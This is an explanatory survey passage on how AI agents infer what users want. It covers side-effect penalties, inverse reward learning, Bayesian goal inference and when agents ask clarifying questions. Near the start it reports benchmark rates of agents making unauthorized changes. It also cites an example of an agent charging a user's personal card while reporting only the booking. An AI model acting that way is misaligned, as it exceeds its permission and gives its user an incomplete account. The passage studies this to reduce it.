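Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent also made an unauthorized change in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. That rate includes ambiguous tasks, where every run counted as meeting the goal and any change the agent made before asking a question counted as unauthorized. The rate on the other 156 tasks was 4.1%, which better measures how often agents do what was asked and something extra. Newer models may do better, and every task contained a deliberate trap, so the rate in ordinary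 office work is probably lower.

Penalizing an agent for every unnecessary change is meant to limit side effects, but it can also discourage harmless changes. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot that might buy coffee rather than make it, because making it affects the water and the coffee machine. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), penalizing only irreversible changes fails when the task itself requires one, as an omelette requires broken eggs. The paper instead proposes rewarding the agent for keeping other tasks possible, since side effects matter largely because people will want something else done afterwards.

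In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) instead infer what a user wants left alone from how things already are. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room, and the vase is still intact. She would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about it, so the robot can infer that she wants it kept intact.

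Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this into a calculation. It describes each state by features, such as the number of broken vases, and represents Alice's wishes by a weight θ for each feature. It then considers every series of actions by which Alice could have reached the present state s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the present state most likely. An intact vase is much more likely if broken vases have a negative weight. A carpet would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on it, so it has little effect on the weights. The algorithm then adds the inferred weights to those for the stated task, with a multiplier the designer sets, and the robot walks around the vase.

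Shah and colleagues compared this algorithm with penalties in small grid worlds. In one world, a toy train circled the room, and a robot with a penalty for any change from the starting state immediately broke the train, because that kept it in the same place. In another, the train needed a new battery. Both penalties they tested treated using up a battery as damage, so the train ran out of power unless the task itself rewarded keeping it going. The new algorithm inferred from the used battery and the running train that Alice wanted batteries used for this purpose.

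The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. When the algorithm was not given Alice's starting point and considered every possible one, the robot avoided the vase again. These experiments also relied on hand-written features and complete knowledge of how each world worked. Later work replaced those features with learned ones.

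An email agent could infer some of what a user wants from how their files are arranged. If the user asks it to free up storage, a folder of photographs sorted by year is evidence that somebody wants to keep them, just as the house of cards in AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) is evidence of deliberate effort. But people do not arrange everything to their liking. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward will not favour cleaning it. An agent asked to tidy an inbox with 40,000 unread messages would be wrong to conclude that the user likes it that way.

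One defence of the assumption is that an agent that could change nothing beyond the stated facts could do very little. Even booking a flight involves filling in forms and charging a card. But it is difficult to decide which other changes to allow. In Long and Chilton's example, the company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card and reports only that it has booked the flight. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, offers a usable test: an unrequested change is unintended if it violates a normal expectation and a careful agent could have done the task without it. For example, making a script executable may be part of the job, but letting every user on the machine edit it generally is not.

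Even so, people do not always agree. Three annotators reviewed some of the changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Their majority view matched the benchmark on 72 of the 78 changes where they had a clear majority, but on others they had none. An agent also has to know what its tools will change before it can apply any such test. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a census of 98,291 registered tools, in which labels describing a tool's effects were common but too coarse to show what a call would do.

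### A single scale ranks everything the user wants

A user might tell an agent, "I can only make one of these on Saturday, my sister's recital or my manager's dinner. Accept one and decline the other." An agent that uses a utility function gives each outcome a number and picks the one with the higher number, but the user may have no ranking of the two.

A utility function gives each option a number, so it must either rank one option above another or treat them as equal. But someone who cannot decide between two events may not value them equally. If they did, a small improvement to one, such as a free taxi to the recital, should settle the matter, yet many people would remain just as stuck. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, in which a person neither prefers one option nor values the two equally. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country, at severe risk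 of poverty, and a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite experimental work showing that people have incomplete preferences.

Their second complaint is that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Knowing that a user preferred the recital last time does not tell an agent whether to choose a nephew's birthday over a client's lunch. Watching more choices does not necessarily help. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more, but a utility function that values only that exact sequence of purchases fits the evidence equally well. The same problem affects methods that infer wishes from behaviour. Shah and colleagues model Alice as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value, so her mistakes are random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are often systematic.

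Defenders of utility functions can accept most of this and still use them. A list of every comparison a user would make would be impossibly long and give little guidance on new choices, while a few numbers can rank thousands of flights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe utility functions as "at best, *approximate* representations of human preferences", but accept that their compactness makes them useful. They consider learned rewards suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, which include much of what people delegate to agents. For other tasks, they want assistants to follow the standards of a good assistant rather than maximize anybody's satisfaction. This is a minority position if the review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* is representative. It found that most of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values did not define values and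 used preferences as a stand-in.

Other notations can represent a user's preferences without ranking every option. An agent can score flights separately on price, travel time and comfort, discard any flight that another matches or beats on every score and beats on at least one, and show the user the rest. A conditional preference network records statements such as "if I arrive the night before, I prefer the cheaper airport", and leaves options unranked when the statements don't imply an order.

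Even a user who knows exactly what they want may have a task that standard reward functions cannot express. These functions are Markov, which means that the reward for a step depends only on the present state and action, not on what happened before. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable behaviours, as a ranking of behaviours, or as a ranking of sequences of actions. It proves that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

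A request shows why. Suppose the user writes, "Ask Priya or Tom to cover my shift, but not both." The agent considers each person in turn, and its state records only whom it is considering. Let P₁ be the reward for writing to Priya and P₀ the reward for not writing to her, with T₁ and T₀ the same for Tom. The totals are:

- Acceptable: P₁ + T₀ and P₀ + T₁
- Unacceptable: P₁ + T₁ and P₀ + T₀

The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both be higher than both of the others, whatever numbers the designer chooses. Abel and colleagues give an example with this structure. In another of their examples, a robot may move in any direction on a grid as long as it always moves in the same one, and its state records only its position.

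Both examples can be fixed by recording more in the state. If the state includes whether the agent has already written to somebody, a reward can easily discourage a second message. A PDDL goal with "or" and "not" can also express the request. The theorem is therefore another case of the vocabulary problem, because it shows that a reward depends on what the designer put into the state. It is not evidence that people want things that numbers cannot capture.

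Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a given environment or determines that none exists. In their tests on random tasks in tiny environments, some tasks were inexpressible under nearly every condition, so the problem is not limited to contrived cases. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who tests a reward on one mailbox therefore cannot assume it will produce the same behaviour in another.

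### The user speaks cooperatively

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners understand more than the literal words because they expect speakers to cooperate. He described these expectations in four groups of maxims, and an agent relies on all of them.

| Maxim | What the speaker should do | What an agent infers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as needed and no more | "Find all users" sets no age limit | The user wanted those aged 18 to 34 |
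| Quality | Say only what is true, as far as they have evidence | "Cancel Thursday's call with Tom" means that there is a call on Thursday | The call is on Friday |
| Relation | Be relevant | "Book a room", just after a meeting invitation, means a room for that meeting | The user has started planning a holiday |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "Back up the folder and delete it" gives the steps in order | The user listed them as they came to mind |

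The translation of the folder request relies heavily on these inferences, since the order of the steps comes entirely from the expectation that people describe steps in sequence. A translator that ignored the maxims would be more literal and much less useful.

Zhang and colleagues drew on Grice and other theorists of communication for the misleading requests in their benchmark. They sort the faults into four families, which concern the user's intention, a false premise, a particular value such as a price, or how the user expresses the request. To check that a rewritten request contained the intended fault, they had two language models independently identify what had changed, and kept the request only if the models agreed. They then ran both the true intention and the one the request expressed. Leaving out a requirement, for instance, should admit more solutions or otherwise change the result,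 while roundabout wording should make no difference.

An agent that took these requests at face value succeeded in 53% of shopping tasks, 50% of retail tasks and 47% of airline tasks. The best agents that asked questions reached 58%, 72% and 59%. No method uncovered more than half of what the user had left unstated, and one published method succeeded in 46% of shopping tasks, which was worse than not asking. The user's limited patience is part of the difficulty. Every question uses some of it, a rejected proposal uses more, and when too little is left the agent has to act on what it knows.

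These requests were faulty by design. To see how common such faults are in real use, Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 conversations from a commercial agent platform. Among those on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user said and meant. These conversations needed more tool calls and received lower scores. The judges had to rely on intentions the platform had extracted, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. Still, about three quarters showed no mismatch, which is a good reason to trust users by default and look for signs of a mismatch rather than question everything they say.

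### What a question can repair

Clarifying questions work best when the problem is in the wording of the request. If the user left out a recipient, they can supply it in one answer. Mistaken beliefs are harder to catch by asking, because a user who thinks the call with Tom is on Thursday will confirm that it is. The agent has to check the calendar first and then ask about the discrepancy.

To avoid unwanted side effects, an agent can ask about the changes its plan is about to make, since these form a short list. A general question such as "What else should I leave alone?" is useless because nobody could answer it fully. In a trial on 115 tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* found that asking for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but also lowered the share of goals they achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. Showing a structured preview of each change lowered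 that share less, but it reduced unauthorized changes significantly in only one model. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot ask Alice only when the stated task conflicts with what it has inferred from the room.

A question can reveal that the user's goal has changed, if the agent asks after the change. If the user has not yet formed a wish, a question cannot uncover one, but a draft or a few concrete options may help the user form one. The agent should ask the user whether to choose the recital or the dinner, because that choice belongs to the user. The answer applies only to that Saturday, and an agent that stores it as a rule that family outranks work has invented a ranking the user never had.

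The user's answers cannot add a missing fact to the vocabulary or let a Markov reward express "one but not both" when the state does not record the first message. A designer has to fix these problems. Until then, the agent can only tell the user which part of the request it cannot represent and offer the nearest thing it can do.

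## Holding several candidate goals at once

An agent can keep several candidate goals for one request, give each a weight, and adjust the weights as the user says and does more. "Take care of this email" has at least four readings, and an agent that keeps only the most likely one has no alternatives when the user's next action suggests a different one. Bayes' rule determines how to adjust the weights, but the agent must first estimate how a user with each goal would behave, which is the hard part.

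### Lists, formulas and sentences

Suresh Babu and Shukla's agent keeps a list of pairs (g₁, p₁), (g₂, p₂) and so on, where each g is a candidate symbolic goal and each p is its confidence score. The agent accepts the top candidate if its score is high enough and far enough ahead of the next one's.

When possible readings of a request differ only in timing, the agent can keep one temporal logic formula for each. For example, "Send Priya the draft and call Tom before noon" may set a deadline for both tasks or only for the call.

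Candidate goals can also be ordinary sentences. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a few possible intentions and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. A sentence can express wishes outside the designer's vocabulary, such as the gentle reminder to Priya. But a planner cannot use a sentence directly, and no simple program can tell whether two sentences describe the same goal.

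### How evidence changes the weights

Let g be a candidate goal, u the user's words and a something the user does next. The probability of all three together factors in two ways:

P(g, u, a) = P(g | u, a) × P(u, a)

P(g, u, a) = P(g) × P(u | g) × P(a | g, u)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(u, a) gives Bayes' rule:

P(g | u, a) = P(g) × P(u | g) × P(a | g, u) / P(u, a)

The divisor is the same for every goal, so the agent can ignore it, multiply the other three numbers for each goal, and scale the results to add up to one. A goal's weight is therefore proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a user with that goal would have said and done what the agent observed.

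Suppose a user says "take care of this email" about a message asking when they are free to meet, and the agent is considering two goals, drafting a reply and archiving the message. Suppose also that the user has archived seven of ten similar emails and answered the other three. People who want a message archived usually say so, so they are less likely to make such a vague request. After making the request, the user opens the calendar.

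| | Reply drafted | Email archived |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probability of these words, given the goal | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Product | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| **Weight after the request** | **52%** | **48%** |
| Probability of opening the calendar, given the goal | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| New product | 0.0090 | 0.0014 |
| **Weight after the action** | **87%** | **13%** |

The words favour a reply but the user's habits favour archiving, so the two goals are almost equally likely until the calendar decides between them. The probabilities 0.10 and 0.04 don't have to add up to one, because each describes a different group of users, and only their ratio affects the result. An action that is equally likely under both goals, such as scrolling down the message, does not change the weights.

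To judge how probable the user's words are under each goal, the agent must also consider what else the user could have said. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) gives the example of a walker told to "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". A long route and a short one both pass two objects, but the long one ends at a sofa, and a speaker who meant it would probably have said "go to the sofa". The paper's system therefore chooses the short route. One neural network proposes routes that fit the instruction, and another scores how likely a speaker would be to describe each route in those words. This method improved accuracy in most of the paper's tests, by up to 10%.

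### CLIPS

Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS) applies the same rule to a person and an assistant working side by side. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. They model the problem as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward but only the person knows what it depends on, in this case the goal.

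CLIPS assumes that the person has a *joint plan* for what they and the assistant should each do. Someone who says "Can you pass me the red key?" has in mind a particular key for the assistant to fetch and a particular door to open with it themselves. If there are three red keys, the plan identifies which one they mean.

For each candidate goal, a planning program estimates Q̂, the cost of reaching the goal if the person takes action aʰ and the assistant takes action aʳ in the current state s. CLIPS treats people as Boltzmann-rational, as Shah and colleagues treated Alice, so cheaper actions are more likely:

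P(aʰ, aʳ | s) ∝ exp(−β Q̂(s, aʰ, aʳ))

A higher β describes a person who plans more accurately. CLIPS does not assume a value for β but treats it as another unknown.

The person's sentence enters through a model of how people talk about plans. CLIPS takes the next steps of the joint plan, keeps the ones worth mentioning, and picks a few at random to form a command in a PDDL-like notation, for example `(handover you me key1) where (iscolor key1 blue)`. A language model that has seen several commands paired with English sentences then supplies the probability of the sentence the person actually spoke. Many commands could lie behind one sentence, so CLIPS adds them up, with π for the joint plan and c for a command:

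P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | π)

CLIPS uses the language model only to score how well a sentence matches a command. It uses a planner and Bayes' rule to infer the person's goal and choose actions. At each step, it multiplies every goal's weight by the probability of the person's action under that goal and, if the person said something, by the probability of the sentence.

It leaves the assistant's own actions out of this product. Otherwise, an assistant that had not yet acted would treat its inaction as part of the person's plan and conclude that the person must want something that requires no help.

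To choose an action, CLIPS averages the cost over the candidate goals, using their weights w:

aʳ = arg min Σ wᵢ Q̂ᵢ(s, aʰ, aʳ)

In one test problem, a player asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two, and only one leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. Suppose the blue gem has a weight of 0.6 and the green gem 0.4. Opening the door that leads to both takes 7 steps whichever gem the player wants. Opening the other door takes 5 steps if the player wants blue and 15 if they want green, an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9. CLIPS therefore opens the door that leads to both, although the other door would be better for the more likely goal.

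### How well CLIPS worked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid world and 25 in VirtualHome, a household simulator. In the grid world, the player wants one of four gems, many of them behind doors that need a key of the same colour. The player takes some steps and gives one instruction. VirtualHome has 6 to 12 possible goals per problem, such as setting a table or preparing ingredients. In one problem, the person puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that they need three of each.

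Two of the comparison systems were versions of CLIPS, one using only the words and the other only the actions. A "literal" assistant interpreted the instruction without considering the person's goal. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, received the rules and a picture of the grid world's final position. A hundred people recruited online also judged 15 grid-world problems each.

| | Weight on true goal, grid world | Precision of help, grid world | Plan length, grid world | Weight on true goal, VirtualHome | Plan length, VirtualHome |
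|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal assistant | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – | – |

Precision here is the share of the chosen forms of help that were among the best available, and plan length is relative to CLIPS. The grid-world row for the literal assistant shows the version that carried out the instruction most efficiently.

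With four gems, spreading the weight evenly would put 0.25 on the true one, so the assistant learned very little from the actions alone. But combining them with the words raised the weight on the true goal from 0.55 to 0.74. No method could reach 1, because some problems leave several goals equally plausible. CLIPS's goal weights also correlated strongly with the human judges' average ratings, at 0.93.

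The plan lengths are less reliable than the goal weights. The researchers measured them with a simulated person who followed a joint plan, which is how CLIPS models people. Its lead would probably shrink with real users who depart from the plan or change their minds. GPT-4V is also several generations old, so its poor result doesn't show how current models would perform.

CLIPS has two larger limitations. It considers every possible goal and command, which is feasible for four gems but not for everything someone might want done with an email. It also never asks a question. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) makes the same criticism of the wider line of work that includes CLIPS, since these methods resolve ambiguity using only the actions and instructions the agent already has.

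### Proposing goals along the way

Later work relaxes the need for a complete list of candidate goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words, and planning for all of them takes a lot of computation.

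Their program instead proposes a few words the player might be spelling, based on the letters stacked so far. When the player puts "i" on top of "nk", "pink" is an obvious guess. Then the player puts "t" on top of "p". The stack "ink" could still become "pink", but someone spelling that word would not have covered the "p" they needed next. The program therefore lowers the weight of "pink", drops it, and proposes other words.

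A version that proposed only two words at a time matched the guesses of 100 participants slightly better than exact inference over every word did, with an overlap of 0.35 against 0.31. The overlap between one group of participants and another was 0.44. In rounds designed to mislead, early moves suggested the wrong word, and both people and the two-word version held on to it for too long.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) replaces the planner with a language model, which predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal. A separate call to the model compares those predictions with what the person did. This avoids the need to write a formal description of every action, but the probabilities now depend on the language model to interpret behaviour as well as speech.

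### Keeping several formulas

When the ambiguity lies in a sentence's grammar, a parser can find the alternatives. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, use the robot instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The robot may have to avoid A only on the way to C, or in either case. These readings give two formulas in signal temporal logic, with F for "at some time" and G for "throughout", both within the next 10 seconds:

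- A matters only for C: F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)
- A matters in both cases: F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

Most translators produce one formula and discard the other reading. This method keeps both, in three steps.

1. A parser returns up to 40 ways of grouping the words, each with a score. Some attach "while avoiding A" to "reach C" and others attach it to the whole choice.
2. Fixed templates turn each grouping into logic. "Reach" becomes F, "avoid" becomes G with a "not", and "while" becomes "and". The templates are the same for every grouping, so any difference between the formulas comes from the grammar.
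3. The program rewrites the formulas in a standard form, merges those that are equivalent, and adds up their scores. It then scales the totals to sum to one.

For this instruction, the first formula gets 0.68 and the second 0.32. The system can then show the user a route for each. A robot that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the looser one, so it could follow the stricter one without asking the user, though it might take a detour.

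The researchers tested the method on 12 sentences. Seven had one reading, and the method returned one formula for each. The other five had between two and five readings each, 14 in all, and the method found all 14 and returned no others. ChatGPT, prompted to list the readings of those five, found 11 of the 14 and returned three wrong formulas, mostly because it started the period of avoiding A at the wrong moment.

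With only twelve sentences, the test is a demonstration rather than a benchmark, and the researchers wrote the templates for sentences of this kind. The method needs explicit time limits and covers little beyond reaching, avoiding, choosing and doing things in order. It would not help with "take care of this email", because that request has only one grammatical structure and its vagueness is in the verb.

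### Goals that emerge in conversation

Some users reveal what they want bit by bit. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) extends the assistance game to this case. The designer of an assistance game usually lists the possible goals beforehand, but in an open-universe game the number of goals is unknown and the set can change during the conversation. For example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", refines it to a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "don't buy dairy" when the agent asks about other requirements. The reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies.

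Their agent, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), holds several candidate sets of goals in ordinary language. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets and the agent removes unlikely ones. To rank the rest, it samples pairs and has the model judge which set fits the conversation better. A win adds two points to a set's win score and a loss adds two to its loss score. If the model finds both sets likely, each gets one winning point, and if it finds both unlikely, each gets one losing point. The agent treats the scores as evidence about the set's true win rate, using a Beta distribution with this mean:

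(wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

The agent acts only on sets with a high mean and a small variance. This mean differs from the weight in Bayes' rule because the weights of rival goals must add up to one, while two rival sets can both have a win rate of 0.85 if they each beat the rest.

Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an agent that read the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. They used simulated users and tested both agents on grocery shopping and on household tasks for a simulated robot. Human raters gave GOOD's shopping baskets 75% on average and the other agent's 65%. On the robot tasks, GOOD scored 63% and the other agent 44%.

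It is less clear that holding several candidate goals at once improved the win rates. In a simpler version of GOOD, the language model picked the most likely set of goals, and human raters gave this version win rates of 77% for shopping and 62% for the robot, about the same as the full version. The difference on the robot tasks was much larger when a language model was the judge, with 76% for the full version and 48% for the simpler one, but the human ratings seem more reliable. The full version was faster than the simpler one, though both took longer than the agent without a list.

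An earlier version of GOOD followed Bayes' rule more closely. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays a person with each candidate goal in turn, and the agent uses the probability the model assigns to the user's actual words as P(u | g). For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. Human raters did not rate this version significantly better than an agent that only read the transcript.

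*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a person's actions as well as their words to infer their goal. Its robot, BALI, helps someone cook a meal that it does not know in advance, using remarks such as "I want a quick Italian dinner" and the ingredients the person fetches. In 967 simulated meals, BALI caused 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal even without asking questions, compared with 13.4 for GOOD.

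BALI's best guess was right about as often as GOOD's (57.5% of the time, against 56.7%), but the true dish was among BALI's top three guesses 98% of the time, against 90% for GOOD. BALI chooses actions that suit several likely dishes at once. It also looks several steps ahead, which GOOD does not, so its fewer unnecessary steps are not due only to better goal inference. The simulated cooks never changed their minds or made mistakes.

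### When the true goal is missing

Because the weights must add up to one, an agent can become confident in the wrong goal when the right one is missing from its list. In the email example, the agent ended up 87% sure that the user wanted a reply. Suppose the user wanted the meeting entered in the calendar, which the agent had not listed. If this goal is added with a prior of 0.20, the other two priors scale down to 0.24 and 0.56. Suppose also that a user with this goal would use those words with probability 0.10 and open the calendar with probability 0.90. The products are now 0.0072 for the reply, 0.0011 for archiving and 0.018 for the calendar entry. The reply falls from 87% to 27%, and the calendar entry gets 68%. The 87% was calculated correctly, but it was valid only if the user wanted one of the two listed goals.

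*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* describes a way for the agent to detect that its list of candidate goals doesn't include what the user wants. The agent adds an "Unspecified Goal" to the list, for which the language model simulates a person with no stated aim. If the user asks for "something refreshing" when the list contains only cocoa and noodles, those words are more probable under the Unspecified Goal than under either of the others. The agent then proposes new goals.

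In a multiple-choice test, adding this entry lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two models only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.2%. But the list always included a correct answer, so the test didn't measure how often the entry helps a model recognize that the right goal is missing. The entry would be most likely to fail in cases like the calendar, where a wrong goal explains the evidence fairly well.

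### Scores that are not probabilities

Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability that a user with a given goal would say certain words. A language model gives the probability of a piece of text, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that factors unrelated to the goal, such as typos and text length, can change it, so they have the model state a score in words instead. Length distorts the scores most when the model scores the goals themselves, because it assigns a detailed goal a lower probability than a short one. The effect is smaller when the model scores the same user sentence under every goal, as in CLIPS, because the sentence's length stays the same.

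Unfamiliar input is another source of error. Fried and colleagues warned in 2017 that their scoring models might be badly calibrated on inputs unlike their training data, so they combined the score from the model that proposed a candidate with the score from the model that checked it.

A modest exaggeration has a large effect because the rule multiplies. The calendar was six times as likely under the reply goal as under the archive goal. If a language model judged it 36 times as likely, the weight on the reply would rise from 87% to 97%. The main version in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a program do the multiplication, which prevents arithmetic mistakes but does not correct the numbers being multiplied.

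The parser scores in Fushimi and colleagues' method are even less like probabilities of what the user meant. One of their sentences tells a robot to reach B within 10 seconds and then C within 15 "while avoiding A". The reading in which the robot avoids A the whole way scores 0.01, but surely more than one speaker in a hundred would mean that, particularly if A is dangerous. The score reflects how the parser tends to attach phrases. To test whether the scores work as probabilities, somebody would have to collect such instructions, ask the speakers what they meant, and check whether readings that score 0.7 are right about 70% of the time.

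### Duplicates that split the weight

Based on the request alone, replying led archiving by 52% to 48%. If the list had contained both "draft a reply" and "write an answer to the sender", each might have received 26%, and archiving would have come first. Duplicates can also inflate a reading's probability, because an agent that gives every entry the same prior gives twice the prior to a reading listed twice.

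The remedy is to merge duplicates and add their weights. This is easy for symbolic goals, because two identical sets of facts are the same goal. Fushimi and colleagues merge formulas after putting them into standard form, and the word-guessing program merges identical words. Ordinary sentences are harder, because comparing their text does not detect paraphrases. The multiple-choice test of GOOD's early version included paraphrases, but every answer had four, and any paraphrase of the right answer counted as correct. The test therefore could not show what happens when one goal is listed in four versions and another in only one.

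Some candidate goals overlap without being duplicates. For example, "draft a reply" includes "draft a reply declining the meeting". Whether to merge them depends on what the agent has to decide next. The agent can treat them as one goal when choosing between replying and archiving, but not when writing the draft.

### A wrong model of the user

All these calculations depend on assumptions about how a user with a given goal behaves. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) shows what happens when those assumptions are wrong. An artificial teacher tells a learner which two of three blocks to put together. One block is plain red, one plain blue and one striped blue, and the teacher may name only one feature of each. In "Put blue next to red", "blue" must mean the plain blue block if the teacher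 mentions stripes whenever there are any, but it could mean either blue block if the teacher always uses colours.

Some teachers preferred to mention colours in their instructions, and others preferred textures. A learner that assumed every valid instruction was equally likely never learned these preferences and kept misunderstanding at the same rate. Another learner restated each goal in its own words, and when the teacher rejected the restatement, it lowered the probability of using those words for that goal. It learned the teacher's preference and did nearly as well as learners whose teacher avoided ambiguity.

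An email agent could learn from corrections in a similar way. Suppose this user says "take care of this" for 20% of the messages they want archived, rather than the 4% assumed earlier. Based on the request alone, the agent would then give archiving a probability of 82%. After the user opens the calendar, replying would lead by only 56% to 44%. With the same evidence, the agent had earlier been 87% sure the user wanted a reply, because it assumed this user phrased requests like everyone else.

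## Noticing that the goal is not settled

If an agent assigns a 56% probability to drafting a reply and 44% to archiving the message, it can draft the reply without any of its tools returning an error. The agent therefore needs to check, before it plans, whether one candidate goal is enough more likely than the others to act on. Researchers have built such checks from confidence scores, records of earlier requests, a model's own estimate of what the user left out, and the empty fields of a tool call. All of these checks miss some unclear requests, though not always the same ones.

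### Wrong goals, wrong tools and bungled calls

Suresh Babu and Shukla define wrong-goal execution as an agent inferring a goal other than the one the user intended and reaching it through a valid series of steps.

Choosing the wrong tool is a different mistake, because the agent may still have the right goal. Suresh Babu and Iyer tested for this mistake with a library of 100 tools, including many plausible wrong choices. Some suit a related task, such as creating an event instead of moving one. Others are wrong only if used too early, such as updating an event before finding its ID. An agent can also choose the right tool for the right goal but call it incorrectly, for example by leaving out the original message's ID, so that a reply starts a new thread.

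Wrong tools and faulty calls often leave traces a program can detect. Suresh Babu and Shukla logged 170 errors in 5,040 test runs, including 128 precondition failures and 24 tool calls the software could not parse. Wrong-goal execution may produce no error, because every call succeeds and the final state matches the goal the agent was working towards.

*OntoPlan* (2026), which describes a planning system for robots, makes a similar distinction. It calls a plan "misdirected" if it targets the wrong object or goal, and "inexecutable" if it fails when a program steps through it. On ten ambiguous tasks, with users answering the system's questions, all ten plans were executable, but two did not reach the goal. When a fixed automatic reply replaced the users' answers, the system reached the goal in only one task.

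### Asking when scores are low or close

GIST-CMTF (Suresh Babu and Shukla) adds a goal check before an existing filter, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF, Suresh Babu and Iyer). The filter searches for the shortest series of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and it shows the language model only the next tool in that series. This prevents many wrong tool choices, but it also makes a wrong goal harder to recover from, because a model that sees only the archiving tool cannot draft a reply instead.

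The check starts from the list of candidate goals and their confidence scores. Let p₁ be the highest score and p₂ the second highest. In its simplest form, the rule has the agent ask a question if

p₁ < τ or p₁ − p₂ < δ

where τ is a threshold and δ a margin, both set by the designer. Suppose "take care of this email" gives these scores, with a threshold of 0.6 and a margin of 0.2:

| Candidate goal | Score |
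|---|---|
| Reply drafted | 0.45 |
| Email archived | 0.35 |
| Email summarized | 0.15 |
| Reply sent | 0.05 |

The top score is below 0.6, and its lead of 0.10 is below 0.2. Either condition is enough to make the agent ask the user. If the user had written "draft an answer to this" and the scores had been 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the agent would have accepted the first goal.

With these settings, the margin is redundant if the scores add up to one. A top score of at least 0.6 leaves at most 0.4 for the second, so the lead is always at least 0.2. For scores that add up to one, the margin can matter only if δ is larger than 2τ − 1. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, the top score of 0.45 would pass, and only the margin would stop the agent from drafting the reply. The margin also matters if the model scores each goal separately, because both scores can then be high, such as 0.80 for drafting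 and 0.75 for archiving.

Suresh Babu and Shukla list other signs a detector could use: a missing detail, a vague verb such as "handle" or "fix", or a goal that would commit the agent to sending, deleting or sharing something. One variant of their system requires a higher score before it reveals tools for such actions.

### A question as an action

In GIST-CMTF, a question to the user has preconditions and effects, just like a tool:

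```
ask about the goal:        {ambiguous_goal}     → {goal_specified}
ask about a person or file: {missing_entity}     → {entity_identified}
ask for permission:        {missing_permission} → {permission_confirmed}
```

When the check finds that the goal is unsettled, the question becomes the only action the model can take.

Because questions have effects, the search that selects tools can also select questions. If a user asks the agent to share a file but doesn't say which one, the plan needs an action that identifies the file, and if only a question can do that, the plan will include the question. This is probably why a version of the system that started with the right goal, and so didn't need the ambiguity check, still asked in 66.7% of runs where the request lacked a detail. The threshold and margin are needed for ambiguous requests, where the search has no single goal to start from.

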